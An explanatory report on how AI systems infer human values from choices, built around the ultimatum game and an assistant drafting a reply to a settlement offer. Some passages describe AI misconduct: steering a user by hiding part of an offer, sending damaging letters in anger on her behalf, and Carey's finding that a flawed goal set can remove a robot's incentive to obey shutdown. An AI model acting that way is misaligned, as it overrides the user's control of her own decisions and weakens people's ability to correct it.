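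Earlier methods for inferring goals assumed that a person's way of behaving stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption by inferring goals from someone who is still learning how to reach them. This approach would suit first-time players who haven't yet understood what a rejection does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can't tell about an agent's beliefs and goals, and how much that limits predictions in new situations.

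*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a condition, published by van der Laan and colleagues in 2026, under which an AI can recover the reward function exactly. The AI must know of some way of behaving that is worth zero on average in every situation. In the ultimatum game, the obvious candidate is rejection, since it leaves both players with nothing. If β is 1 and the responder rejects $2 in 98 per cent of cases, accepting must then be worth about −4 to her. But rejection is worth zero only if she gets no satisfaction from punishing the proposer, so using the condition requires already knowing part of what the AI is trying to infer from her behaviour.

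We could also look at how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that his hand is better. Both explanations fit the call, even though the goals are opposites. Someone who could read her reasoning like a computer program could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, but only if they knew what each part of the program stood for. This is the hard part with human brains, as the disagreement over what insula activity means has shown.

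Asking people what they value is usually easier than inferring it from their choices. The responder who insulted the proposer in Xiao and Houser's experiment would have seemed content with her $4 if an AI had seen only that she accepted it. But an AI also needs a model of how people's statements relate to their values. People may not know why they rejected an offer, or may prefer to say they acted on principle when they acted in anger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. Still, a responder who rejected $2 can say that she would have taken it if a coin toss had decided the split, or that she wishes she had taken it from the proposer. An AI could not have learned either from seeing her reject it once.

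## What AI models infer, and how people act when an AI learns from them

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, develops its model of human behavior by training on huge amounts of text. Nobody gives it a formula for interpreting people's choices, so researchers have to test it to find out how it interprets them.

### Models that expect people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, ran two such tests. In the first, five models predicted people's choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. The researchers had real choices from at least 15 people for each of 9,831 such problems. They compared both the predictions and the real choices with the rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average.

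People followed the rule only loosely (a correlation of 0.48). When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. Predictions from the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, had a correlation of 0.57 with the rule, so the more capable models exaggerated people's rationality more.

Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked what proportion of people would choose each gamble, instead of what one person would choose. A model predicting one person's choice has to name one gamble even when people are almost evenly divided, which could make its predictions look more consistent than people's choices are. They also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those answers were closer to what humans had done than its predictions for humans were.

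In the second test, the models inferred preferences from choices instead. They compared pairs of choices someone had made and judged which was better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes one sweet and gives up two others probably likes it more than someone who had nothing else to take. Each model's comparisons produced a ranking of 47 choices. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of an ideal observer who assumes that people choose rationally, and at 0.97 with rankings by human participants in an earlier experiment.

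People therefore assume much the same about one another, although their own choices are less rational than that. This makes the model's error hard to notice, because a user who checks its interpretation against her own judgement will usually agree with it. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices between gambles, so they can't say whether people overestimate each other's rationality as much as the models do.

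"Rational" means something different in each test, and both meanings matter in the ultimatum game. With the gambles, it means earning as much money as possible on average. A model that predicts responders will do this will underestimate how many reject an offer of $2. With the sweets, it means reliably choosing what you like best, whatever that is. If a model assumes responders are this reliable, it will draw too strong a conclusion about their preferences from a single rejection.

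In the noisy-choice formula, the AI's conclusion depends heavily on β, which represents how reliably it assumes people choose. In the earlier example, with a β of 1, one rejection raised the probability that the responder dislikes inequality from 50 to 89 per cent. The probability would rise to 98 per cent with a β of 2, which assumes more reliable choices, but to only 57 per cent with a β of 0.1. An AI that overestimates people's reliability is too quick to treat a rejection made in anger or by mistake as a considered preference.

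### Newer models and the average person

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested the much newer GPT-5.4. They showed the model and 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, working conditions and many other respects, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it agreed with a given person about 68 per cent of the time, so its answer was a better guide to that person's choice than another person's answer was.

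People's inconsistency explains part of this. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74 per cent of the time, while the model's answers hardly varied. Allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people truly prefer in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. They also estimate that one person in five, on average, truly prefers the other life.

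GPT-5.4 was much worse at identifying who those people were. The researchers gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money, risk and altruism. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. A model with similar abilities could correctly predict that about half of responders in the ultimatum game will reject $2 without being able to explain why a particular responder did.

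Neither team asked a model to tell one motive from another. A direct test could describe a responder who rejects an 8–2 split when the proposer could have chosen 5–5 but accepts it when he had no choice, then ask the model whether she would accept the same split if a coin toss decided it. If the model inferred that her likely motive was retaliation, it should predict that she would accept.

### How models play the game themselves

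In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six language models play the ultimatum game, asking how much they would offer and the smallest share they would accept, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The models played for themselves in some versions and advised a person in others, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The table shows averages over all these versions.

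| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Human proposers offer about 40 per cent on average. Llama 3.3's average of 44 per cent is close to that, but this doesn't show that it understands people best, because its offers varied widely between versions of the task. It offered about nine tenths of a $10 sum when it played for itself, but recommended offering about a fifth when it advised a person.

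A model's own play is weak evidence of how it interprets people's behaviour. As a responder, it only has to decide what it would accept, and it could accept one cent while correctly predicting that most people would refuse. As a proposer, it needs some prediction of what the responder will do, but its offer also depends on its goal. A model that offers 60 per cent might predict that people will reject anything less, or it might give the other player's earnings more weight than its own.

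Many of the models' generous offers, including Mistral's recommendation to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, came with the explanation that a larger share lowers the risk of rejection. But Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

The advice to people is more informative, since someone who asks how much to propose presumably wants to earn some money. When the other player was also a person, GPT-5 mini recommended offering only a few per cent of the sum. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people accept a quarter or more, and calculate that a proposer who followed the model's advice would lose about 92 per cent of what he could have earned. One of the model's explanations was that a rational responder should accept any amount above zero. GPT-5 mini may have been repeating the textbook solution instead of predicting what a person would do, but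 anyone who followed its advice would usually earn nothing.

### Rejecting more when an AI is learning

A better model of human choice would need data on how people actually choose, but people may choose differently when they know an AI is learning from them.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with 213 people online. Each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI, which they would face in a later session with larger bonuses. A picture of a webcam reminded them about the training in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

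The people training the AI accepted fewer offers of $1 to $3. The difference was fairly small, about 0.36 standard deviations based on the test statistic. There was no reliable difference for offers of $4 to $6.

These people might have been acting out of self-interest, since an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the later session. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who knew that only other participants would meet the AI. This group rejected more unfair offers than the comparison group that was not training an AI, by about 0.69 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.62 for people who expected to meet the AI themselves. The two training groups did not differ reliably, so the prospect of personal gain seems to have added little.

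Rejecting an offer cost almost nothing in these experiments. The bonus was 5 per cent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $2 cost 10 cents if that round was chosen, and less than half a cent on average. The results show that people will change their answers when they are training an AI, but not that they would give up much money to do so.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same effect across five experiments. When they later invited participants back and told them their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one earlier still rejected more unfair offers.

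### Teaching, intuition or habit

People who train an AI may reject more offers because they want to teach it to be fair. The results for the group that trained an AI only for others fit this explanation. However, *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, reports a similar effect when participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI. They may have imagined someone else using it, but they had less reason to teach it anything. They also didn't know how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues point out that it might have used participants' answers to maximise its own earnings or minimise theirs.

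Another explanation is that thinking about AI training just brings out people's intuitive reaction to unfairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this in three experiments where people trained an AI that would later respond to offers from them or from others. To earn as much as possible, a participant should have accepted every offer, because she would get the money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues infer that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

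Self-interested teaching does not easily explain that result. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted an AI that stands up to greedy proposers would also have rejected the offers. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* says that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives in the 2024 experiments, and it quotes Wouter Kool as saying of the participants, "They could just be taking the easy way out."

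In the 2023 experiments, only the people training an AI saw the webcam picture, so they may also have rejected more offers because they felt watched. Students in Hefei were much more willing to turn down money when someone would know about it. Showing the webcam picture to everyone, and telling only some people that an AI was learning, would separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of training an AI.

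Treiman and colleagues interpret the persistence of the change as a habit, but people might also have changed their minds. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who answered on behalf of a strict Teacher came to see some offers as less fair. People who spend a session teaching an AI about fairness might persuade themselves in the same way. The difference between a habit and a new conviction matters when an AI infers what people value, because they might be glad to lose a habit left over from an experiment but would probably endorse a new conviction.

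Either way, the AI could misjudge her. Suppose a responder would normally accept $2 out of $10 but insists on $3 while an AI is learning from her. An AI that used Fehr and Schmidt's formula and ignored its own effect on her would estimate her α at 0.75 instead of 1/3. Its model of her is misspecified because it leaves out the AI's presence. If she sticks to her new minimum afterward, the estimate will keep predicting her answers correctly, so more observation won't reveal that the training session changed them.

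### When people think an AI has predicted them

People also choose differently when they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) showed this in four studies with 1,305 people. The main task was a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

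In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B. When a random wheel determined the contents instead, 26 of 100 did. In the second study, 42 to 45 per cent took only Box B with an AI, compared with 15 per cent with a random device. The AI had not actually predicted anything, and participants had no information about its accuracy.

Participants rarely explained their choice by saying that they liked one option better. Those who took only Box B tended to refer to the AI's prediction, as if their choice and the contents of the box were linked. Someone who inferred preferences from these choices alone might instead conclude that two people in five don't want an extra dollar. When Naito and Shirado asked about imaginary situations such as a job interview, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI.

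In the last study, people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted that one group would take both boxes and that the other would take only Box B. Its overall accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent even though it never changed its predictions, because people in the first group increasingly took both boxes. A developer who looked only at the accuracy might have thought that the AI was learning to predict people better.

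### Bargaining with an AI

The other player may also be an AI, in which case the responder has to decide whether rejecting its offer hurts anyone. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested how much this matters with 78 people in Osaka. Each person bargained over 100 points for ten rounds, with other people or with GPT-5.4. A responder who rejected an offer could make a counteroffer, but her points were then worth 60 per cent less.

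One group played against people. A second played against the AI and knew that the AI's points would not count towards anyone's payment. The third also played against the AI, but each participant's payment had a 50 per cent chance of depending on what an AI earned against someone else, so rejecting the AI's offer might take money from another participant. The table shows how people responded to opening offers of less than half.

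| Proposer | Opening offers below half that people accepted |
|---|---|
| A person | 85.3% |
| An AI whose earnings went to nobody | 86.0% |
| An AI whose earnings might go to a person | 97.6% |

The AI nearly always offered 40 points. A responder could not gain by rejecting this offer, because even a counteroffer that gave her all 100 points would have been worth only 40 to her. People were about as willing to reject it anyway when the AI's earnings went to nobody as when the proposer was a person. They almost stopped rejecting when a person might receive the AI's share.

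Inequity aversion predicts the opposite, because the responder could end up behind another person only when another participant might receive the AI's 60 points. A responder who wants to retaliate has little reason to reject in that case, since the person who would lose the money didn't make the offer. The most likely explanation is that people didn't want to take money from someone who had done nothing wrong, much as the responders in Pfister and Böhm's experiment spared the bystander.

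The evidence is limited. Each of the two AI groups had only 26 people, and the difference between them comes from 18 rejections in one and 3 in the other, so a few stubborn bargainers could account for much of it. The researchers also never said outright that an AI's points might go to another participant, so people had to work this out from the payment rule. On the other hand, that rule made a participant's own answers less likely to affect her pay, so rejecting cost her less on average, which should have led to more rejections.

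The human proposers were less sensitive to who would benefit. They offered other people 41.7 points on average and the AI about 38, whether or not a person might receive the AI's earnings.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people accept less from an AI than from a person. Participants in the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues treated the two alike, as did the responders in Osaka. TechRound, a news site, reports that researchers at University College Dublin found people more lenient towards an AI. In their study, 49.2 per cent of participants found an offer of 10 cents acceptable when it supposedly came from an AI, compared with 37.5 per cent when it came from a person. But Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people.

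Participants in these experiments may have had different beliefs about what happens to an AI's money, and an AI that learns from such bargaining needs to know those beliefs. Suppose a responder accepts 40 points because a stranger would otherwise lose 60. An AI that thought nobody would receive the 60 points might conclude that she is content with a small share, when she was actually being considerate to the stranger.

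## How an AI should act when several motives fit

An AI may have to act for someone without knowing why she turned money down. Suppose a woman and her former business partner are dividing the $10,000 left from their closed company. He offers her $2,000. If they can't agree, legal fees will use up nearly all of the money. She tells the AI assistant that handles her correspondence that she won't take the offer. It stays open until Friday, and the assistant has to draft a reply.

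Her refusal fits at least four motives, and each calls for a different reply.

| What she may want | The reply that would suit her |
|---|---|
| An equal split | A counteroffer of $5,000 each |
| An acknowledgement that he wronged her | A request for a written apology, with the money second |
| Time to cool down | No reply until she has slept on it |
| A name for not giving in | A flat refusal that their business contacts will hear about |

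The assistant could also write a compromise that turns down the $2,000, says she feels badly treated, and invites a better offer by Friday. That would partly satisfy her whichever motive she has.

### Taking the refusal at face value

The simplest policy is to do what she says. The money and the quarrel are hers, and the assistant can infer very little about her motives from one refusal. If she is making a mistake, she bears the consequences, and she can change her mind before Friday. The policy also protects a user who wants to be known for standing firm.

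Developers have their own reason to favour this policy. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

The assistant can respect her choice and still give her reasons to reconsider. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a distinction that the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch draw between rational persuasion and exploiting flaws in how people decide. Hausman and Welch define autonomy as "the control an individual has over his or her evaluations and choices". Rational persuasion leaves that control intact, while exploiting those flaws undermines it, even when the person benefits. The assistant can therefore tell her that legal fees would use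 up the money, but it shouldn't leave her refusal unsent and hope that she forgets about it.

But her instruction only rules out accepting the $2,000. The assistant could still make a counteroffer, demand an apology or simply refuse, so it needs some idea of what she wants.

### Acting on the likeliest motive

People who help others often guess at their motives, and usually they have to, because questions take time and attention. An assistant that asked about every ambiguity would be more trouble than it was worth. If a user has complained for months that her partner never apologised, asking whether she wants an apology might annoy her.

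Suppose, for illustration, that a reply matching her motive is worth 10 to her, a reply matching a different motive is worth 0, and the compromise is worth 4 whatever her motive. If the four motives are equally likely, a guess is worth 2.5 on average, so the compromise is better. Guessing the most likely motive becomes better once its probability passes 40 per cent, because the guess is worth 10 times that probability on average.

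The probability is the least reliable part of this calculation. In the earlier example, the 56 per cent chance of fair shares would make a guess worth 5.6, but that probability was based on invented rejection rates. If the true probability were 35 per cent, the guess would be worth 3.5 and the assistant should have compromised.

An assistant with many users would also repeat its mistakes. If 56 per cent of people in this position want an equal split, an assistant that always acts on the most likely motive fails the other 44 per cent. Current models may be prone to this, since GPT-5.4 was good at picking the life that most Americans prefer but poor at identifying the people who disagree.

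### What she would want if she were calm and informed

Perhaps the assistant should act on the choice she would make with a clear head and all the facts, rather than on tonight's refusal. Economists who study human error have a similar idea, which Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call preference purification. When a person's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of them as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without error, and judges what is good for them by that choice.

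Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the approach popular in their book *Nudge*. They say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Their stated aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". That is a large part of the appeal, because a helper who corrects a mistake seems only to be carrying out the person's own wishes, not overruling them as a parent does when rationing a toddler's chocolate.

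Some choices can reasonably be called mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy customers, who often fail to pick the cheapest of several tariffs for the same product. If the user refused because she misread $2,000 as $200, the assistant should tell her.

A harder case is an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then decided the price at which they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. Nobody can give a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't show which price is the mistake.

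A field experiment on snacks resembles the settlement case more closely. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Hunger explains the pattern but doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice. The same problem arises if the user refuses $2,000 in the evening but would accept it the next morning.

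According to Infante and colleagues, preference purification assumes that every person contains an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences that a psychological shell distorts. They see no good reason to believe in this agent. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every relevant fact, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner still has Joe's feelings. He knows that the cake would be more enjoyable and the fruit healthier, but there may be no calculation that settles which matters more. If there isn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently.

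The user could be in the same position. Even if she knew everything about legal fees and had unlimited patience to work through her options, she might still feel insulted by $2,000, and no principle of reasoning determines how many dollars an insult is worth.

"Calm and informed" describes two different changes, since information corrects her beliefs and calming down changes her feelings. Someone has to decide that her calm feelings count for more. She could decide that herself. If she once told the assistant never to let her answer this man while she was furious, it would be acting on her decision when it suggested that she wait. Without something like that, the assistant would be deciding for her which feelings count for more.

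Defenders of purification have tried to defend it without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural from structural rationality, roughly the difference between reasoning well and having attitudes that fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences need not come from an inner agent, which avoids the implausible psychology. But the account gives the assistant little guidance, because the user could make her attitudes fit together in more than one way. She could take the money and let the insult go, or refuse the money and accept the loss.

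Dropping the inner agent may answer the psychological objection and still leave a helper unsure which choice to support. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a more modest method. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a planner discards choices a person made when she was too impaired to take in information or carry out her decisions, and keeps only the rankings that are consistent across the rest. Where the remaining choices conflict, the planner has "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". Under this method, the assistant could ignore tonight's refusal if she was too angry to read the offer. But if she said yes on Tuesday and no on Wednesday, with a clear head both times, the assistant would have no purified preference to act on.

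### Keeping several motives open

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a different approach, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on goals that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each set of goals the person might have, so it benefits from anything that helps it tell them apart, including watching, waiting and asking. The person can also act to teach the robot, whereas in ordinary reward inference the AI only observes.

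In a related model from 2017, a robot can carry out a plan, drop it, or let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the robot is unsure whether the plan is good, and the person stops only bad plans, leaving the decision to her is at least as good as either alternative. The advantage shrinks as her decisions become less reliable, and a robot that is certain about the plan gains nothing by consulting her. An AI that shows a user a draft before sending it gives her the same kind of veto.

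In the settlement, suppose the time and irritation of a question subtract 1 from the value of the outcome to her. If her answer is always accurate, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If it is accurate with probability *p* and the assistant simply follows it, asking is worth 10*p* − 1.

| What the assistant does | Average value when the four motives are equally likely |
|---|---|
| Guesses a motive | 2.5 |
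| Sends the compromise | 4 |
| Asks, and the answer is always accurate | 9 |
| Asks, and the answer is accurate three times in four | 6.5 |
| Asks, and the answer is accurate half the time | 4 |
| Asks, and the answer is no better than chance | 1.5 |

Asking is better than the compromise only if her answer is accurate more than half the time. If the question made her worse off by 3, because she was in a meeting or sick of the subject, her answer would have to be accurate more than 70 per cent of the time. A strong initial guess also makes asking less useful. When one motive has a probability of 80 per cent, guessing is worth 8, and following her answer is better only if it is accurate more than 90 per cent of the time.

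All of this assumes that her real motive is on the assistant's list. Suppose instead that she refused because of a clause in the settlement that bars her from opening a similar business, a motive the list leaves out. Her partner raises his offer to $5,000 and then to $5,500 but keeps the clause, and she refuses both times.

The assistant, which hasn't considered the clause, tries to explain these refusals with its four motives. Suppose it assumes she would refuse each new offer 5 per cent of the time if she wanted an equal split, 10 per cent if she only needed to cool down, 15 per cent if she was protecting her name, and 60 per cent if she wanted an apology. If it started by treating the four motives as equally likely, the two refusals raise the probability that she wants an apology to 91 per cent. It now values demanding an apology at 9.1, slightly more than the 9 it could get by asking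 a user who always answers accurately. So it stops asking and demands an apology that she never wanted.

The two refusals were a warning sign, because on the assistant's assumptions the chance of two in a row was only about 10 per cent. The assistant could have allowed for surprises by adding a fifth possibility, "none of these", with the same initial probability as the others and a 50 per cent chance of each refusal. After the two refusals, the probability of the apology motive would then be 56 per cent and that of "none of these" 39 per cent, and asking would still be worthwhile. The question would have to be open, because she could not tell the assistant about the clause if it asked her to choose from its four motives.

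The same weakness matters for safety. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a mistake in the set of goals a robot considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. That incentive is one of the main benefits people hope for from assistance games.

### Why her answer may be wrong

The user may not know why she refused. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. People can give a sensible explanation for a choice without knowing what caused it. Buskens and colleagues suspected something similar when selfish responders reported anger after rejecting an offer.

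She may also know her motive and prefer not to say. Wanting an equal split sounds better than wanting to see him grovel or being too angry to think. If she wants a reputation for not giving in, she has a reason to tell everyone, including her assistant, that she is acting on principle. In an assistance game, the person gains whenever the robot learns her goals, but a real user may worry about who else will read the conversation, or may hope that the assistant will bargain harder if it thinks she won't compromise.

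Asking about a person's motive can also change their choice. Srivastava and colleagues found that students rejected fewer low offers when they could blame their anger on an earlier task. An assistant that asks "Are you refusing because you're angry?" may unintentionally talk someone out of refusing.

These errors are unlikely to be random, so the assistant can trust some answers more than others. Suppose that users who want an equal split or an apology say so, while users who need to cool down and users who want a reputation for firmness all claim to want an equal split. Half of the answers are accurate, so always acting on the answer is worth 5 − 1 = 4, the same as the compromise. But everyone who claims to want an apology does want one. If the assistant requests an apology when the user says she wants one, and sends the compromise when she says she wants an equal split, the average is (10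 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 − 1 = 4.5.

The AI would probably do even better to ask her about terms instead of motives. It could ask whether she would take the $2,000 if it came with a written apology, or whether $5,000 would settle the matter if he never apologised. She might answer these questions wrongly too, but she only has to know what she would accept, not why, and the AI can use her answers directly in a draft.

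### Doing what a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI serving one person in a particular role should aim to meet the standards appropriate to that role, rather than to satisfy the person's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, these are the standards of a good assistant. Preferences still matter as evidence of what those standards are.

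Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the ratings help a model approximate standards such as harmlessness, and that the method doesn't recover a "true reward function" in anyone's head. Developers, by contrast, often describe it as learning what people want.

A lawyer's role determines much of what she should do for a client, without any theory of the client's motives. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle, consult the client about how to pursue their aims, and explain matters well enough for them to decide. A lawyer following these rules would tell the client about the $2,000 offer, go through its terms, warn them about fees and the Friday deadline, and accept only if the client agreed. She would owe the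 client all of this whether they were angry, acting on principle or worried about their reputation. She would probably also mention the clause about opening a similar business, because she has to explain the terms, not just guess why the client might refuse them.

Role-based standards help less with the wording of the reply. Lawyers have a duty to consult the client about means because they can't work those out from the role alone. A good lawyer might ask for an apology or a counteroffer, and choosing between them takes some knowledge of the particular client. General-purpose assistants also lack the long history of cases and complaints that has shaped the standards for lawyers. For now, the companies that build these assistants write most of the standards for them.

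### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match it. They want Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the deeper goals behind them. They also want Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life, and to give weight to her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

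Askell and colleagues say Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what the user wants. This is similar to acting on the most likely motive, except that Claude shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They also consider it a fault to ask more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. In one of their examples, a business has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. Claude might compromise by answering formally in both languages, because the business may have meant only to require formality.

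Anthropic's rules on honesty limit what Claude could do for a user who wants a reputation for not giving in. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest with the other side without representing their interests, and it should basically never lie. Claude could keep the user's minimum private, but if she has said she would take $3,000, it could not tell her partner that she will never take less than $5,000.

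OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision includes a section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

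*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually think as "a decision the user has already made".

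This limits how preference purification can be used. OpenAI's model may estimate what the user would think after a night's sleep and use that to choose what to mention to her, but not to decide for her. The objection from Infante and colleagues is much weaker here, because even if there is no fact about what a calmer version of her would want, the user can say that the suggestion doesn't appeal to her.

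The two companies would probably want much the same reply here. Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as built on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's document as more concerned with character. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of them, since few people would object to a reminder that it can wait, but a refusal that could come from either temper or principle is a harder case.

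Neither company gives a threshold for when to ask. The most useful rule comes from a since-replaced version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask questions as appropriate. The assistant can remind the settlement user of the deadline without knowing her motive, because she needs the reminder in any case, but the uncertainty matters a great deal if it is about to tell her business contacts that she has refused.

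### What the assistant should send

The assistant should begin with information that would help her whatever her motive is. It should tell her what she would have without a deal, when the offer expires, and what else the agreement would commit her to. Then it should ask what would make a settlement acceptable, and give her a chance to answer in her own words before suggesting two or three specific terms. It can mention that the reply could wait until morning. Once she has answered, it should show her a draft.

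If she doesn't answer and Friday is close, the compromise is the best remaining option, provided she has given the assistant permission to write on her behalf. It upholds her refusal and leaves room for a counteroffer, an apology or a change of mind. Acting on a confident guess would be better on average only if the assistant had good evidence for one motive, which a single refusal doesn't provide.

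She may also read the figures, decline to explain herself, and ask the assistant to send a flat refusal tonight. The assistant should then send it, even if it expects her to regret doing so by Saturday.

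## Which mistakes about values do the most harm

If the assistant sends a flat refusal and the user regrets it on Saturday, she may have lost $2,000, but she knows what happened and can write to her former partner again. A smaller mistake can do more damage if it affects many people and nobody notices. Suppose one AI misjudges a user and costs her $3,000 before she corrects it the next day. Another misjudges a million users and costs each of them $1 a week, too little for any of them to notice, but a total of $52 million after a year.

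The harm from a mistake about values depends on how much each person loses, how many people lose, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether those people can notice and object. It also depends on whether the mistake produces evidence that seems to confirm it. For example, if an AI wrongly believes a user loves spicy food and suggests only Sichuan restaurants, she will eat at many of them, and her visits will seem to confirm the belief.

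### Misreading one person's refusal

An AI that assumes people want only money has to treat a refusal on principle as a mistake. It might then try to get the user to accept by hiding what she objects to, for example by describing the $2,000 offer without mentioning the $8,000 her partner would keep. She would gain money but lose control of her own decision. She might never find out, because the steering works only while she doesn't notice it. If she accepts, the AI will treat this as new evidence that she wanted the money all along.

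Sometimes an AI should treat a choice as a mistake. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost a match to the program AlphaGo after playing at least one move that guaranteed defeat. AlphaGo shouldn't infer that he likes losing, because everyone knows that a Go champion wants to win. There is no such common knowledge about what the user wants from the settlement. Language models tend to expect people to choose whatever pays most, so they may be prone to mistaking a deliberate choice for an error. However, the evidence covers only how they predict choices, not whether they steer people away from them.

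An AI can also mistake passing anger for a lasting value. Suppose the user says in a fury that her partner should suffer for this, and the assistant writes to his clients about how he treated her. She may be horrified the next morning, but the clients will already have read the letters. Her partner may well retaliate, which would make her angry again and seem to confirm that she wanted a fight. Russell imagines a frustrated mother who slaps her ten-year-old daughter and immediately regrets it. A robot that saw this should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not to a taste for cruelty.

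But Russell doesn't think a robot should ignore anger. If the mother is angry because her daughter won't do her homework, the anger shows how much she wants the girl to do well. The user's anger likewise suggests that she cares how her partner treated her, even if she doesn't want revenge. An AI also can't assume that most refusals would disappear overnight, since a 24-hour wait didn't reduce rejections when players were dividing ordinary sums of cash.

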